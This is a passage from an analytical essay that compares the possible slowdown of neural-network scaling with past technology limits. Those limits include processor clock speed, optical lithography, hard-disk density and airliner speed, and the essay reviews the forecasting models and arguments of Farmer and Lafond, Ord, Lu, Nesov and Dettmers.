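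The index also doesn't measure cost. Its rise is compatible with Ord's estimate because companies were raising both reinforcement learning and inference compute by large factors at the time. A point on the scale has no fixed practical meaning, so we can't conclude from a rise of 14 points a year that models became useful twice as fast.

Results outside the tests are easier to interpret. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946, as The Decoder reported. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), by the mathematician Sophie Huiberts, describes an AI-generated algorithm that OpenAI released in November and that solved one of the main open problems in linear programming. Anthropic announced in October that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.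 Such proofs had historically taken experts years. A program or a mathematician can check the answers in all these areas, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning.

### The AI100 panel's view

Every five years, a panel of experts writes an assessment for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The latest panel, which had 12 members and was chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, published its report on 10 November 2026. The panel credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years but, as Constantin reports, found that developers were running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for leading models cost too much. It expected further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

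This describes 2024 and 2025 better than 2026. OpenAI published its loss record 12 days after the report, which shows pre-training improving faster than at any time since 2022. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, then released Anthropic's curve, which also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The largest open models grew from 1.6 to 2.8 trillion parameters in 2026. Any shortage of data had not yet stopped progress at these companies.

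The panel's point about cost has more support. Growth in chip sales has slowed from sixfold a year to 2.5-fold, and training runs can't keep growing twice as fast as the supply of chips. Within a few years, either spending must rise to a significant share of the world economy or training compute must grow more slowly. Epoch AI expects a slowdown rather than a sudden halt, because even constant spending would keep adding chips, and the chips would keep improving.

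The panel also wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way", because its effects did not show up in economic statistics or companies' returns. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reportedly reached almost $45 billion by May 2026, five times its level at the start of the year. But the industry was spending about twenty times that amount a year on chips and data centres.

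## How well the stops were predicted

In most of the earlier cases, some engineers knew years in advance what would limit their technology, but they were much worse at predicting when the limit would start to matter. Experts also announced many limits that engineers then got past, so there were large errors in both directions.

### Intel's forecasts of clock speed

Intel's forecasts of clock speed were at first far too low. In 1989 its engineers extrapolated from twenty years of data and predicted that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at over 250 megahertz. The Pentium 4, released in late 2000, had 42 million transistors, close to the forecast, but ran at 1.5 gigahertz, six times the forecast speed.

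The next forecasts were too optimistic. When the Pentium 4 was new, Intel told AnandTech that its 2005 processors would run at 10 gigahertz on less than 1 volt, and that it would print them with extreme ultraviolet light. Intel's fastest chip in 2005 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, and chipmakers didn't use extreme ultraviolet light in volume production until about 2019.

Intel's engineers already understood that power was the main obstacle. In 1999 Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's processor research, showed a chart comparing the power density of processors with that of a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014). In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (February 2001), Patrick Gelsinger, then Intel's architecture chief, calculated that chips would draw far too much power for any practical use if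 transistor counts and clock speeds kept doubling every two years while voltage hardly fell. He told the audience that he didn't think anyone knew how to cool a 5,000-watt chip, according to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips*. He suggested putting several processors on one chip, adding cache and building circuits for special tasks, all of which chipmakers later did.

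Yet the same paper ends by predicting a clock speed of 20 to 30 gigahertz for 2010, which from 1.5 gigahertz is growth of 30 to 35 percent a year. That is still very fast, though slower than in the previous decade, when by Gelsinger's figures clock speed rose 50-fold, or about 48 percent a year. Gelsinger repeated the 30-gigahertz prediction a year later, this time for the typical desktop computer, in a speech reported in Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002).

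| Forecast | Year it was for | Predicted clock speed | Intel's actual clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989 | 2000 | over 0.25 GHz | 1.5 GHz |
| Intel, about 2000 | 2005 | 10 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| Gelsinger, 2001 | 2010 | 20–30 GHz | under 4 GHz |

Gelsinger may have expected engineers to solve the power problem, as they had solved others. The 1989 forecast probably also encouraged him to be ambitious. He cited it as a prediction that had seemed bold but turned out too cautious, and presented his own in the same spirit.

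### The industry roadmap

The wider industry had even more warning. Dennard's team described the leakage problem in 1974. In 1995 Dennard and two colleagues published guidelines for designing transistors up to 2004, and concluded that leakage would remain fairly manageable until then, a date that proved almost exactly right.

The engineers who wrote the industry roadmap coloured a requirement red if nobody knew how to meet it. The 1999 edition had so many red entries at 100 nanometres that they warned of a "Red Brick Wall" that could block further scaling by 2005. Two years later they thought the industry might reach it as early as 2003. Clock speed did stop rising at about that time, but transistor density kept rising, partly because Intel found a better gate insulator.

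The roadmap's figures for clock speed took much longer to change. Up to 2000, the roadmap projected that clock speed would double with each generation, with faster transistors providing a factor of 1.4 and shorter pipeline stages another 1.4. In 2001 its writers accepted that the stages could not get much shorter and dropped the second factor. They kept the first, and the 2005 edition still projected that clock speed would rise about 17 percent a year until 2022. In 2007, three years after Intel cancelled Tejas, they finally added a chip's total power to the list of limits and cut the projected growth rate to about 8 percent a year.

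Even 8 percent annual growth was too high a forecast. At that rate, the 4.7 gigahertz in the 2007 edition would have grown to about 17 gigahertz by 2024, when Intel's fastest chip reached 6.2 gigahertz. Other institutions adjusted even later. Slides by the National Research Council (2011) quote a US defence advisory report from March 2009 that still assumed Moore's law would make each chip "intrinsically" faster.

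The roadmap describes these figures as targets that the industry might miss where it had no known solution, so they may not have been forecasts. A researcher who compared the editions for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) could not determine whether the 2007 revision corrected a bad forecast or gave up on an ambitious target. The researcher asked Dennard, who declined to separate wishful thinking from hard facts. "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game," he replied, adding that Texas Instruments had quit far too early.

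Dennard's answer makes sense if being too pessimistic costs more than being too optimistic. Suppose a chipmaker gains $10 billion by preparing for the next doubling if it arrives, and loses $2 billion if it doesn't. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of the doubling is above one in six. It can therefore make sense for a company to plan for something it considers unlikely, and outsiders who read the plan as a forecast will be too optimistic.

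### Limits announced too early

Optical lithography, the method of printing circuits with light, has the longest record of premature announcements. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, examined predictions of its end going back to 1977. The experts had a sound formula:

finest line = *k* × *λ* ÷ *NA*

Here *λ* is again the light's wavelength and *NA* is the lens's numerical aperture. The factor *k* depends on the rest of the process, including the light-sensitive film. In the late 1970s experts believed that *NA* could not go much above 0.167, that *k* was about 1, and that wavelengths below 240 nanometres were impractical. With these values, the finest possible line would be 1.44 micrometres wide.

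| | Wavelength | *NA* | *k* | Finest line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment of the late 1970s | 436 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 micrometres |
| Limit predicted at the time | 240 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 micrometres |
| Best values known by 1994 | 240 nm | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 micrometres |
| Later machines, one exposure | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.25 | 0.036 micrometres |

The physics was right, but all three numbers that experts put into the formula later changed. Experts took the limit on *NA* from machines that used mirrors, and new machines with glass lenses soon exceeded it. They had also rejected larger lenses because such lenses keep the image sharp over a smaller depth. Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the width of the finest line, but they learned to work with a depth about equal to that width. Better films and process control then lowered *k*. Henderson concludes that experts had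 mistaken the current performance of components and the current habits of users for absolute limits.

The experts of 1994 made a similar mistake when they put the limit at about 0.2 micrometres and expected another technology to take over at the leading edge within three or four years. Chipmakers were still using 193-nanometre light to print the most advanced chips in 2018.

These errors were expensive. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, an effort that SemiWiki says rested mostly on the false belief that optical methods would stop at 0.25 micrometres. Forecasts for extreme ultraviolet light, which did eventually succeed optical methods, were also wrong. In 2002 Hank Hogan reported that the industry expected its best machines to use it by the end of the decade. That was about ten years too early.

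People announced the end of Moore's law just as often. People in the industry joke that the number of people predicting its death doubles every two years. *Scientific American* asked on its January 1996 cover whether the end of microchip progress was in sight (Pountain 1996, *Idealog 18*). G. Dan Hutcheson, who wrote the cover article with his father, later became a firm defender of Moore's law. In Chip History's *When the death of Moore's law*, he puts his own record on the question at 38 to 0.

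Repeated false alarms are a reason to demand better evidence for the next warning, but they can't show that it is false. In 2020 the density of the most advanced chips was still on or slightly above its long-run trend, and fifty years of data supported anyone who dismissed the latest warnings. Growth in density then slowed sharply. The current roadmap delays one of its main targets, lines and gaps 8 nanometres wide, from 2028 to 2033.

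Moore's own forecast may have been one of the better ones. A Slashdot post by javipas, *End of Moore's Law in 10-15 years?*, says that in 2007 he gave his law another 10 to 15 years. That range, 2017 to 2022, fits the slowdown in density fairly well, though not the earlier slowdown in cost per transistor. But the post adds that Moore had wrongly predicted the end before, and repeated predictions made it likely that one would eventually be right.

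### Disk drives and supersonic fleets

Mark Kryder made a forecast for 2020 just before the trend named after him broke. In *After Hard Drives*, Kryder and Kim (2009) assumed that density would keep growing about 40 percent a year. A small two-platter drive would then hold about 40 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40, or $1 per terabyte.

By 2014 most platters of that size held 500 gigabytes, and The Register wrote that the forecast of 20 terabytes per platter by 2020 would not come true. In 2025 disk storage still cost about $15 per terabyte.

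Kryder and Kim's main aim was to find out which of 13 other kinds of memory could compete with disks on price, not to forecast disks, and they used the 40 percent as an assumption. Their main conclusion, that disks would remain cheaper per terabyte, was correct. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009) reports that Kryder told the website PhysOrg this result had surprised them. Disks stayed cheaper even though they improved far more slowly than the study assumed, partly because the other kinds of memory also fell short of expectations.

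Forecasters did better once they could see the slowdown in the data, four years after it started. *patting myself on back* (2017) reproduces a 2014 analysis by Preeti Gupta of the University of California, Santa Cruz, which found that the fall in disk prices had begun to slow in 2010, before the floods in Thailand. By 2014 the industry projected improvement of 20 percent a year, and Gupta's graph also showed a more cautious projection of 10 percent. Prices actually fell about 13 percent a year from 2012 to 2025, closer to the cautious projection.

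Forecasts for supersonic airliners were the furthest off. At an airline industry conference in 1967, forecasters predicted a market for 1,250 of them between 1972 and 1978, according to FlightGlobal. Concorde's British manufacturer expected to sell at least 250 Concordes, but airlines flew only 14.

Boeing based a major design decision on such forecasts. It expected supersonic aircraft to take over passenger travel and leave the 747 to carry freight, so it made the main deck wide enough for two shipping containers side by side. The wide cabin helped make the 747 a success with passengers.

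Forecasters had assumed airliners would keep getting faster without checking closely enough whether airlines would pay for more speed. By about 1980, after Concorde had spent several years in service, the US Office of Technology Assessment correctly expected subsonic aircraft to dominate long routes for the rest of the century. Yet FlightGlobal's 2001 article ended by predicting a revival of fast jets led by Boeing's Sonic Cruiser, which Boeing dropped the following year.

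### Testing trend extrapolation on many technologies

Individual cases can make any method look good or bad. In 1965 Moore extended a line through a few points, and it held for a decade, though he recalled thirty years later that he had expected little precision. Kryder and Kim extended a line through fifty years of data, and it failed at once. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested extrapolation on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer, to find out how well it usually works.

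They picked a past date, forecast later costs using only the data up to then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Repeating this for every possible date gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

Their model is a random walk with drift:

*y*(next year) = *y*(this year) + *μ* + *n*

*y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the average yearly change, and *n* is a random shock. In a random walk, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so the shocks add up, whereas in a model with a fixed trend line, the cost returns to the line after a bad year.

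To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond averaged the last *m* yearly changes and assumed that the average would continue for *τ* years. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, the expected squared error is

*K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* in the last bracket comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The *τ*²/*m* comes from the error in estimating the average change from only *m* years, which grows with every year the estimate is projected forward. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate *K* too.

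| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 years of data | Typical error with 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 *K* | 1.1 *K* |
| 5 | 4.5 *K* | 2.6 *K* |
| 10 | 7.7 *K* | 4.1 *K* |
| 20 | 14.1 *K* | 6.7 *K* |

Actual forecast errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but were about 1.4 times larger because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After Farmer and Lafond adjusted the model for this, it matched the errors well. The method can therefore estimate how reliable its own forecasts are, which few experts can do. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

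The model also gives the probability that a technology will not improve. Solar panels had been getting about 10 percent cheaper each year, and Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The model is less reliable about stops because it assumes that a technology's average rate of improvement never changes. In Farmer and Lafond's data, for example, the price of hard disk storage fell about 44 percent a year, with a *K* of 0.32. From 2012 to 2025, it fell only 13 percent a year. A forecaster applying the model to the earlier figures in 2012, even with the adjustment for runs of good and bad years, would have put the chance of such a slow decline at only about 1 in 200. One such event among 53 technologies could be bad luck, but this one had a physical cause that engineers knew about and the model did not include.

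Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, and find that breaks were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. But their choice of data may make breaks look rarer than they are. They left out 13 technologies whose costs showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, and many of their series are short. The chemical data end in the early 1970s, so any later slowdown is missing. The study also covers only costs, so it provides no direct evidence about airliner speed or clock speed. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, technologies improved slightly less than predicted, as one would expect if some of them were slowing down.

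Adding a second method of extrapolation gives little protection against a bad forecast. Lafond and colleagues found that when a forecast based on time was badly wrong, one based on cumulative production was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### Reference classes and mechanisms

Farmer and Lafond forecast one technology from the behaviour of many others, which is called reference class forecasting, or taking an outside view. Taking an inside view means understanding how the technology itself works and what will limit it. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, compared the two in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013). He gave clock speed as an example where the inside view was better, because few other trends had a similar cause and the physics of transistors was well understood.

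A reader of *Model Combination and Adjustment* suspected hindsight bias and asked whether anyone had predicted the breakdown. The roadmaps and Intel's forecasts suggest that understanding the mechanism made a good forecast possible but didn't guarantee one. Engineers had predicted the leakage and the heat, and some had given about the right date. But Gelsinger still forecast 30 gigahertz, although he understood the heat problem as well as anyone.

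The outside view has a different weakness, because its forecast depends on which reference class the forecaster chooses. In 2001 one forecaster could have grouped clock speed with transistor density and disk capacity, which had outlasted many predictions of their end. Another could have grouped it with the speed of airliners and the efficiency of power plants, which had stopped improving. Both would have had real precedents, but they would have reached opposite conclusions about whether clock speed would keep rising.

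Muehlhauser recommends combining several reference classes, giving more weight to those most like the case, and then adjusting the result if the mechanism is well understood. For clock speed, the reference classes might have given a moderate chance of a stop within ten years. Gelsinger's power calculation should then have raised that estimate a lot, because continuing the trend required a large drop in voltage that nobody knew how to achieve. For lithography, the adjustment should have been smaller, since a better lens or film could move the limit.

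### Confidence in forecasts about AI

The prediction that training compute will stop growing fivefold a year deserves considerable confidence. Like Gelsinger's calculation, it is mostly arithmetic, because continuing the trend would require spending to more than triple every year. The date is less certain, since investors or much faster economic growth could delay the slowdown by several years.

Predictions that models will soon stop improving deserve less confidence, because they resemble the predictions about lithography. Someone who expects a shortage of text to end progress has to assume that developers can't get much more from repeated text, synthetic data or reinforcement learning. Like the experts' value for *NA*, these assumptions depend on current methods, which could change. The announcements in 2024 that pre-training had reached its limit already look premature, given the fall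 in OpenAI's losses in 2026.

Forecasts that progress will continue at its present rate also have problems. AI companies' plans for larger models and data centres resemble the roadmap's targets more than neutral forecasts. A company that fears falling behind may build for another tenfold increase in scale even if it doubts that the increase will be worthwhile. The plans are therefore good evidence of what the companies will attempt, but weaker evidence of the result.

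The trends are also short. Regular scaling of language models goes back only to about 2019. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, *τ*²/*m* equals *τ* when the forecast covers as many years as the data. For a forecast from 2026 to 2033, uncertainty about the trend's true rate would therefore add as much to the squared error as seven years of new shocks. Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. Their results are for costs and may not apply to test scores or time horizons, but they don't support narrow error bars on a fast trend with seven years of history.

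## What the cases share and where neural networks differ

Neural networks resemble each of the older technologies in some way, but not every resemblance helps in judging whether their scaling will stop.

| Quantity | What limited it | What replaced it | What users lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor clock speed | Leakage kept voltages from falling, so faster chips ran too hot | More cores, then graphics processors | Automatic speedups for existing programs |
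| Transistor density and cost | Extra manufacturing steps, and memory cells that stopped shrinking | Chiplets, stacked dies and specialised circuits | Much cheaper transistors at every node |
| Hard disk density | Small magnetic grains were either unstable or too hard to write | Heat-assisted recording and more platters, with flash for fast storage | Rapidly falling storage prices |
| Steam plant size and efficiency | Hot steel weakened and corroded, and large units broke down more often | Combined-cycle gas turbines | Steadily cheaper electricity |
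| Airliner speed | Drag, noise and too few passengers willing to pay | Lower fuel use, better safety and longer range | Shorter flights |

### Patterns in the older cases

Most of these quantities still improve, but at a fraction of their earlier rates. Airliner speed and the average efficiency of American coal plants stayed flat.

Usually the next step was possible but cost more than it was worth. Concorde flew, and Intel could probably have cooled Tejas. Even the minimum voltage of a chip depends on how fast customers want it to run. According to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), simple circuits can run at around 200 millivolts, a fifth of the usual supply voltage at the time, and slow circuits of this kind may use a hundredth of the energy. Disk drive write heads come closer to a purely physical limit, because nobody has found a suitable material that produces a stronger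 magnetic field.

Several technologies, including processors and hard disks, had a safety margin that hid the approaching limit for decades. Airliners are an exception, because engineers could directly measure the extra drag near the speed of sound.

The replacement usually improved a different quantity, though combined-cycle plants continued to raise the efficiency of power generation. How much users lost depended on what they needed. *Climbing down Charney's ladder* (2020) describes computing after Dennard scaling as "slower arithmetic, but more of it". This suits climate models poorly, because they calculate each moment from the one before. A global model detailed enough to resolve clouds might need an entire exascale computer, one of the world's largest, to simulate one year per day, so a century would take more than three months.

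### Leakage and the supply of text

Leakage didn't shrink along with the transistor. The irreducible loss and the limited supply of human text are two possible counterparts in neural networks.

The irreducible loss is a poor match for leakage. It makes up a growing share of the loss as models improve, but it consumes no resources, whereas leakage wasted more power in each generation of chips.

The supply of text is a better match, because exponential growth can hide a shortage until shortly before it matters. The largest training sets known in 2024 used at most 4 percent of the estimated stock, but at their rate of growth they would use all of it in less than four years. More parameters could then make up for only part of the shortage. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large version of Chinchilla trained on the same text would lower the loss only from 1.974 to 1.893.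 The data term limits this improvement in the same way that, in Amdahl's law, the sequential part of a program limits the speedup from adding processors.

Sparse models reach the limit sooner because they need more text. Nesov estimates in *Slowdown After 2028* that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, using one in 32 of its parameters for each token, would ideally need 1,400 trillion tokens. A developer with 100 trillion would have to repeat them 14 times, well beyond the roughly five repetitions that do little harm.

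Developers may be able to get around the limited supply of human text, though, because a model can produce new training data by attempting problems whose answers a program can check. Chip engineers have no such option with leakage, because they cannot change Boltzmann's constant. The comparison between the two limits is therefore strongest for abilities that a model can learn only from human text.

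### The rising price of each step

Chipmakers needed ever more researchers to keep Moore's law going. Bloom and colleagues found that the number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which is about 14 percent more researchers for each two-year doubling of transistor counts. Neural networks need a much steeper increase in compute. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, each further 5 percent cut in loss takes about 2.8 times as much compute. But a doubling of transistors and a 5 percent cut in loss aren't equally valuable, so we can't tell from these numbers which technology gave better value.

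Toby Ord makes the steep rise in compute the main point of *The Scaling Paradox*, the essay published by Forethought. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. The compute needed then grows as the 20th power of accuracy:

*C* = *k* × *a*²⁰

*C* is compute, *a* is accuracy and *k* is a constant. Raising accuracy by 10 percent takes 1.1²⁰, or 6.7, times as much compute. The exponent is 11 for data and 13 for parameters. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a power of its size, but that power is rarely above 3.

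Image recognition showed a similar pattern earlier. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, found that compute had risen with at least the ninth power of the improvement, so halving the error rate took more than 500 times as much compute. Statistical theory required only the fourth power, and they thought the gap might mean that better methods remained to be found. They also called the cost of further improvement unsustainable, at a time when training GPT-3 had cost a little over $4 million, but companies have since spent far more.

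Scaling may still be worthwhile despite its steep costs, because the value of a better model may rise steeply too, as Ord accepts. Under the 2020 scaling law, tripling compute raises accuracy by only 5.6 percent, so revenue would have to triple for each 5.6 percent improvement to keep up with the cost of compute.

Ben West raised this possibility in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), pointing to two OpenAI charts in which the company's compute and revenue both roughly tripled every year. Ord doubted that the extra compute had caused the extra revenue. That would require revenue to rise almost exactly in proportion to compute, even as the company switched from pre-training to reinforcement learning and inference. He thought it more likely that rising revenue had determined how much compute OpenAI could afford.

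Ord's explanation that airlines stopped paying for speed because each doubling saved half as many hours as the last is plausible. AI models may not follow that pattern, since a small improvement can let a model finish a job that was useless when almost finished. West thought it too simple to assume that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. Neither Ord nor West had good data on how a model's value changes with its ability. That was West's main question, and the economic case for further scaling depends on the answer.

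### From clock speed to cores, and from pre-training to reasoning

Chipmakers added cores when clock speeds levelled off, and AI companies similarly turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning when larger pre-training runs gave disappointing results in 2024. Both alternatives suit some tasks better than others. More cores help programs that divide into independent parts, and reinforcement learning works best on problems with checkable answers. Ord warns that test scores have therefore become less representative of how well models do on other tasks.

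Reasoning also adds to the computation needed for every answer. In *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) compare it to Turbo Boost, an Intel feature that briefly raises a processor's clock speed for demanding work. This seems a better comparison than extra cores, because with both reasoning and Turbo Boost, a user can spend more resources on a hard task and avoid doing so on an easy one.

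The comparison with clock speed has become less convincing since OpenAI's pre-training recovered in 2026. Clock speed has never returned to its old rate of growth, and chipmakers in 2005 had no similar way to restore it. Before the recovery, Ord expected companies to keep using pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference, perhaps dividing compute among them in a ratio of 3 to 1 to 2.

### Energy per chip and energy per answer

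Lin and colleagues also argue that large models face an "energy wall" like the power wall that stopped processor clock speeds from rising around 2005, because serving a very large model to many users takes an enormous amount of power. They expect developers to combine models of different sizes, as some phone chips combine fast cores with efficient ones. In one existing technique, a small model generates the next few tokens and a large one checks them, which makes generation two to three times faster.

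The paper is a conceptual survey with no new experiments, and its comparison overlooks an important difference in how energy limits the two technologies. Processor designers had to remove heat from a few square centimetres of silicon, but developers can spread a neural network over as many chips as they can afford, so they are limited mainly by the cost and supply of energy.

Lin and colleagues also compare dark silicon with the idle experts in mixture-of-experts models. But chip designers would have preferred to switch on their dark transistors, whereas developers leave experts idle on purpose to save compute.

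A limit on chip efficiency would matter more. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the energy for one useful operation has fallen from about 100 joules in the 1940s to around a picojoule, and efficiency has doubled about every 1.57 years. The estimated minimum for current chip technology is around a tenth of a picojoule, which chips would reach in about five years at the historical rate.

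The floor depends on what counts as an operation, though. Hennessy's slides list 0.03 picojoules for adding two 8-bit numbers, which is already below the floor, and 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching data from memory outside the chip. Engineers could therefore still save a lot of energy by moving less data, even if arithmetic stopped getting more efficient.

*The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats electricity supply as the main constraint and says that AI capability grows with available power multiplied by the efficiency with which whole systems use it. Epoch AI, by contrast, thinks developers can afford to solve most power problems. If CSIS is right, slow grid connections could delay growth for years, but they would limit how fast developers can build rather than what a network can learn.

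### Larger models and larger turbines

Utilities kept ordering larger steam units until breakdowns and slower growth in demand offset most of the savings. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI soon withdrew, had a somewhat similar history.

Demand can also change while a large data centre is under construction, a risk that utilities knew well. Epoch AI once estimated that Meta's Hyperion site would take four to five years to complete. Meta now expects much of the capacity by January 2028, but a demand forecast can go wrong even in that time.

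A large model can pay for itself in ways that a large turbine can't, because a developer trains a model once and can copy it almost for free, while a utility has to buy another turbine for every new unit. The developer can also use the large model to train smaller ones, so it may be worth building even if it is too expensive for customers to use directly. Faults also matter less, because the developer can restart from the last saved copy if chips fail during training. Model sizes have begun to rise again, so the early disappointment doesn't show that developers have reached the best size.

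### Falling prices, physical limits and better algorithms

Moore's law described a product that became cheaper as it improved, whereas a neural scaling law describes how much more compute a developer needs to lower the loss. In AI, the closest counterpart to falling transistor prices is the price of a fixed level of ability, which has dropped faster than transistor prices ever did. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the price of matching GPT-3.5's score on the MMLU exam questions fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, halving about every three months. A given level of ability can therefore become much cheaper even while the best models become more expensive to train.

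Dennard scaling also gave engineers faster circuits for no extra power, whereas developers of neural networks have had to pay for more computation at every step. Neural network scaling is therefore more likely to stop because budgets no longer grow than because a scaling law suddenly fails.

No known physical constant limits a network's ability in the way that 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current limits a transistor. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) derives how quickly the benefit of extra training energy falls under a power law. With an exponent of 0.05, each additional joule lowers the loss about one-eleventh as much after a tenfold increase in compute. These diminishing returns follow from the fitted curve and don't show that a limiting constant exists or that training is close to a thermodynamic limit. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that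 much more efficient learning is at least physically possible.

Better algorithms can lower the cost of training even if chips don't improve. Ord points out that they reduce *k* in the formula above but leave the 20th power unchanged. Clock speeds also had a second source of improvement, shorter pipeline stages, but those gains ended when stages reached about 12 gate delays. Nobody has identified a similar limit for training algorithms, but that may only be because researchers understand them less well.

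AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Lin and colleagues cite figures in which engineers used AI for about 60 percent of their work but could fully delegate at most 20 percent of their tasks. If the share they can delegate keeps rising, developers could get more research done without hiring in proportion. Ord thinks models may eventually find better algorithms themselves and speed up their own improvement. But computers also helped engineers design better computers, and sustaining Moore's law still took more researchers every decade. To avoid the same pattern, automated research would have to become more productive faster than the remaining problems become harder.

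Neural networks also depend on chip improvement. If chips stopped getting cheaper or faster and spending stayed constant, compute would stop growing. Hennessy calls the present situation "déjà vu". General-purpose processors levelled off around 2012, by his account, and specialised AI chips have now largely used up the easy gains of their first decade.

### The efficiency-doubling model

Chien-Ping Lu has tried to calculate how fast models could improve if the power used to train them stopped growing but efficiency did not. Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, expresses the result as the loss after *t* years divided by the loss at the start:

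*R* = (1 + (2^(*γt*) − 1) ÷ (*γ* × ln 2))^−*κ*

Here *γ* is the number of times efficiency doubles each year, and *κ* is the exponent of the scaling law. The outer bracket is the total compute used so far, in multiples of the first year's compute. Raising it to the power −*κ* gives the fall in loss.

Suppose *κ* is 0.048 and efficiency doubles every two years, so *γ* is 0.5. After 20 years, 2^(*γt*) is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The bracket comes to about 2,950 and *R* is 0.68, so loss has fallen by 32 percent.

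| Efficiency doubles every | Time for the loss to fall 32% |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 years |
| 1 year | 11 years |
| 2 years | 20 years |
| Never | about 3,000 years |

Without efficiency gains, a developer who didn't want to wait would need about 3,000 times as many chips.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the most realistic row is the one closest to a six-month doubling time. If chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year and algorithms three times as efficient, total efficiency grows 4.2-fold a year. Hardware alone would double it only about every two years. Most of the projected progress therefore depends on algorithms, whose improvement is harder to measure and predict.

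The model assumes that power stays constant, that efficiency keeps doubling at the same rate and that *κ* never changes. It also adds up compute from every year, although a new neural network can't fully reuse the computation spent on older ones. That last assumption makes little difference. If a network could use only the compute of the 20th year, *R* would be 0.72 instead of 0.68.

Leaving out the irreducible loss has a much larger effect. Lu's 2026 version includes this floor and applies the same equation only to the loss above it, with a *κ* of 0.063. Over 20 years of two-year doublings, the loss above the floor falls about 40 percent. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies a *κ* of about 0.18, which would make the loss above the floor fall 76 percent. But only about 8 percent of Chinchilla's loss lies above the floor, so its total loss would fall 6 percent, not the 32 percent that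 the 2025 version gives.

The equation therefore gives a poor forecast of the loss, let alone of what models will be able to do. Lu's broader argument, that scaling can continue only through repeated gains in efficiency once budgets stop growing, is more convincing. Lu regards Moore's law as a shared expectation that helped companies organise such gains, and thinks AI needs a similar one, though AI has no agreed schedule yet.

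### The cases for and against a stop

Nesov makes the best argument that scaling will stop, because much of it is arithmetic. Nesov estimates that the largest training systems will become about 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028, growing 3.55-fold a year. At that rate, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov doubts anyone will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. If funding stayed constant, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. Lower profit margins on chips could bring that date forward by about three years.

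Natural text would run short at about the same time. Nesov also doubted in 2025 that reinforcement learning could make up for it. In one study that Nesov cites, models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggested that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The mathematical results of 2026 make it less likely that reinforcement learning can do only this, though they don't show how much of the new ability came from it.

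Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University expects hardware to end scaling sooner. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) argues that chips' performance per dollar has improved little since around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as shorter number formats, while moving data took more resources relative to computing. He argues that better chips used to cancel out the exponential cost of scaling but no longer do, so in December 2025 he gave scaling one or two more years.

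Dettmers is right that many of these gains can't be repeated, but his essay overstates the change. According to Epoch AI's figures, AI chips have kept improving in performance per dollar since 2023. Better hardware also didn't cancel out the cost of scaling before 2018. Compute grew 1,000-fold between a leading image recognition system of 2012 and one of 2018, and Thompson and colleagues attribute only a factor of six to better hardware. Most of the rest came from using more chips for longer.

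Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, reaches the opposite conclusion about the same hardware. According to Together AI, the computing company where Fu also works, leading training runs often achieve only about 20 percent of their chips' peak speed, and running finished models often uses less than 10 percent. Raising the training figure from 20 to 60 percent would triple useful training compute without new chips, but at the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, that equals only about eight months of scaling.

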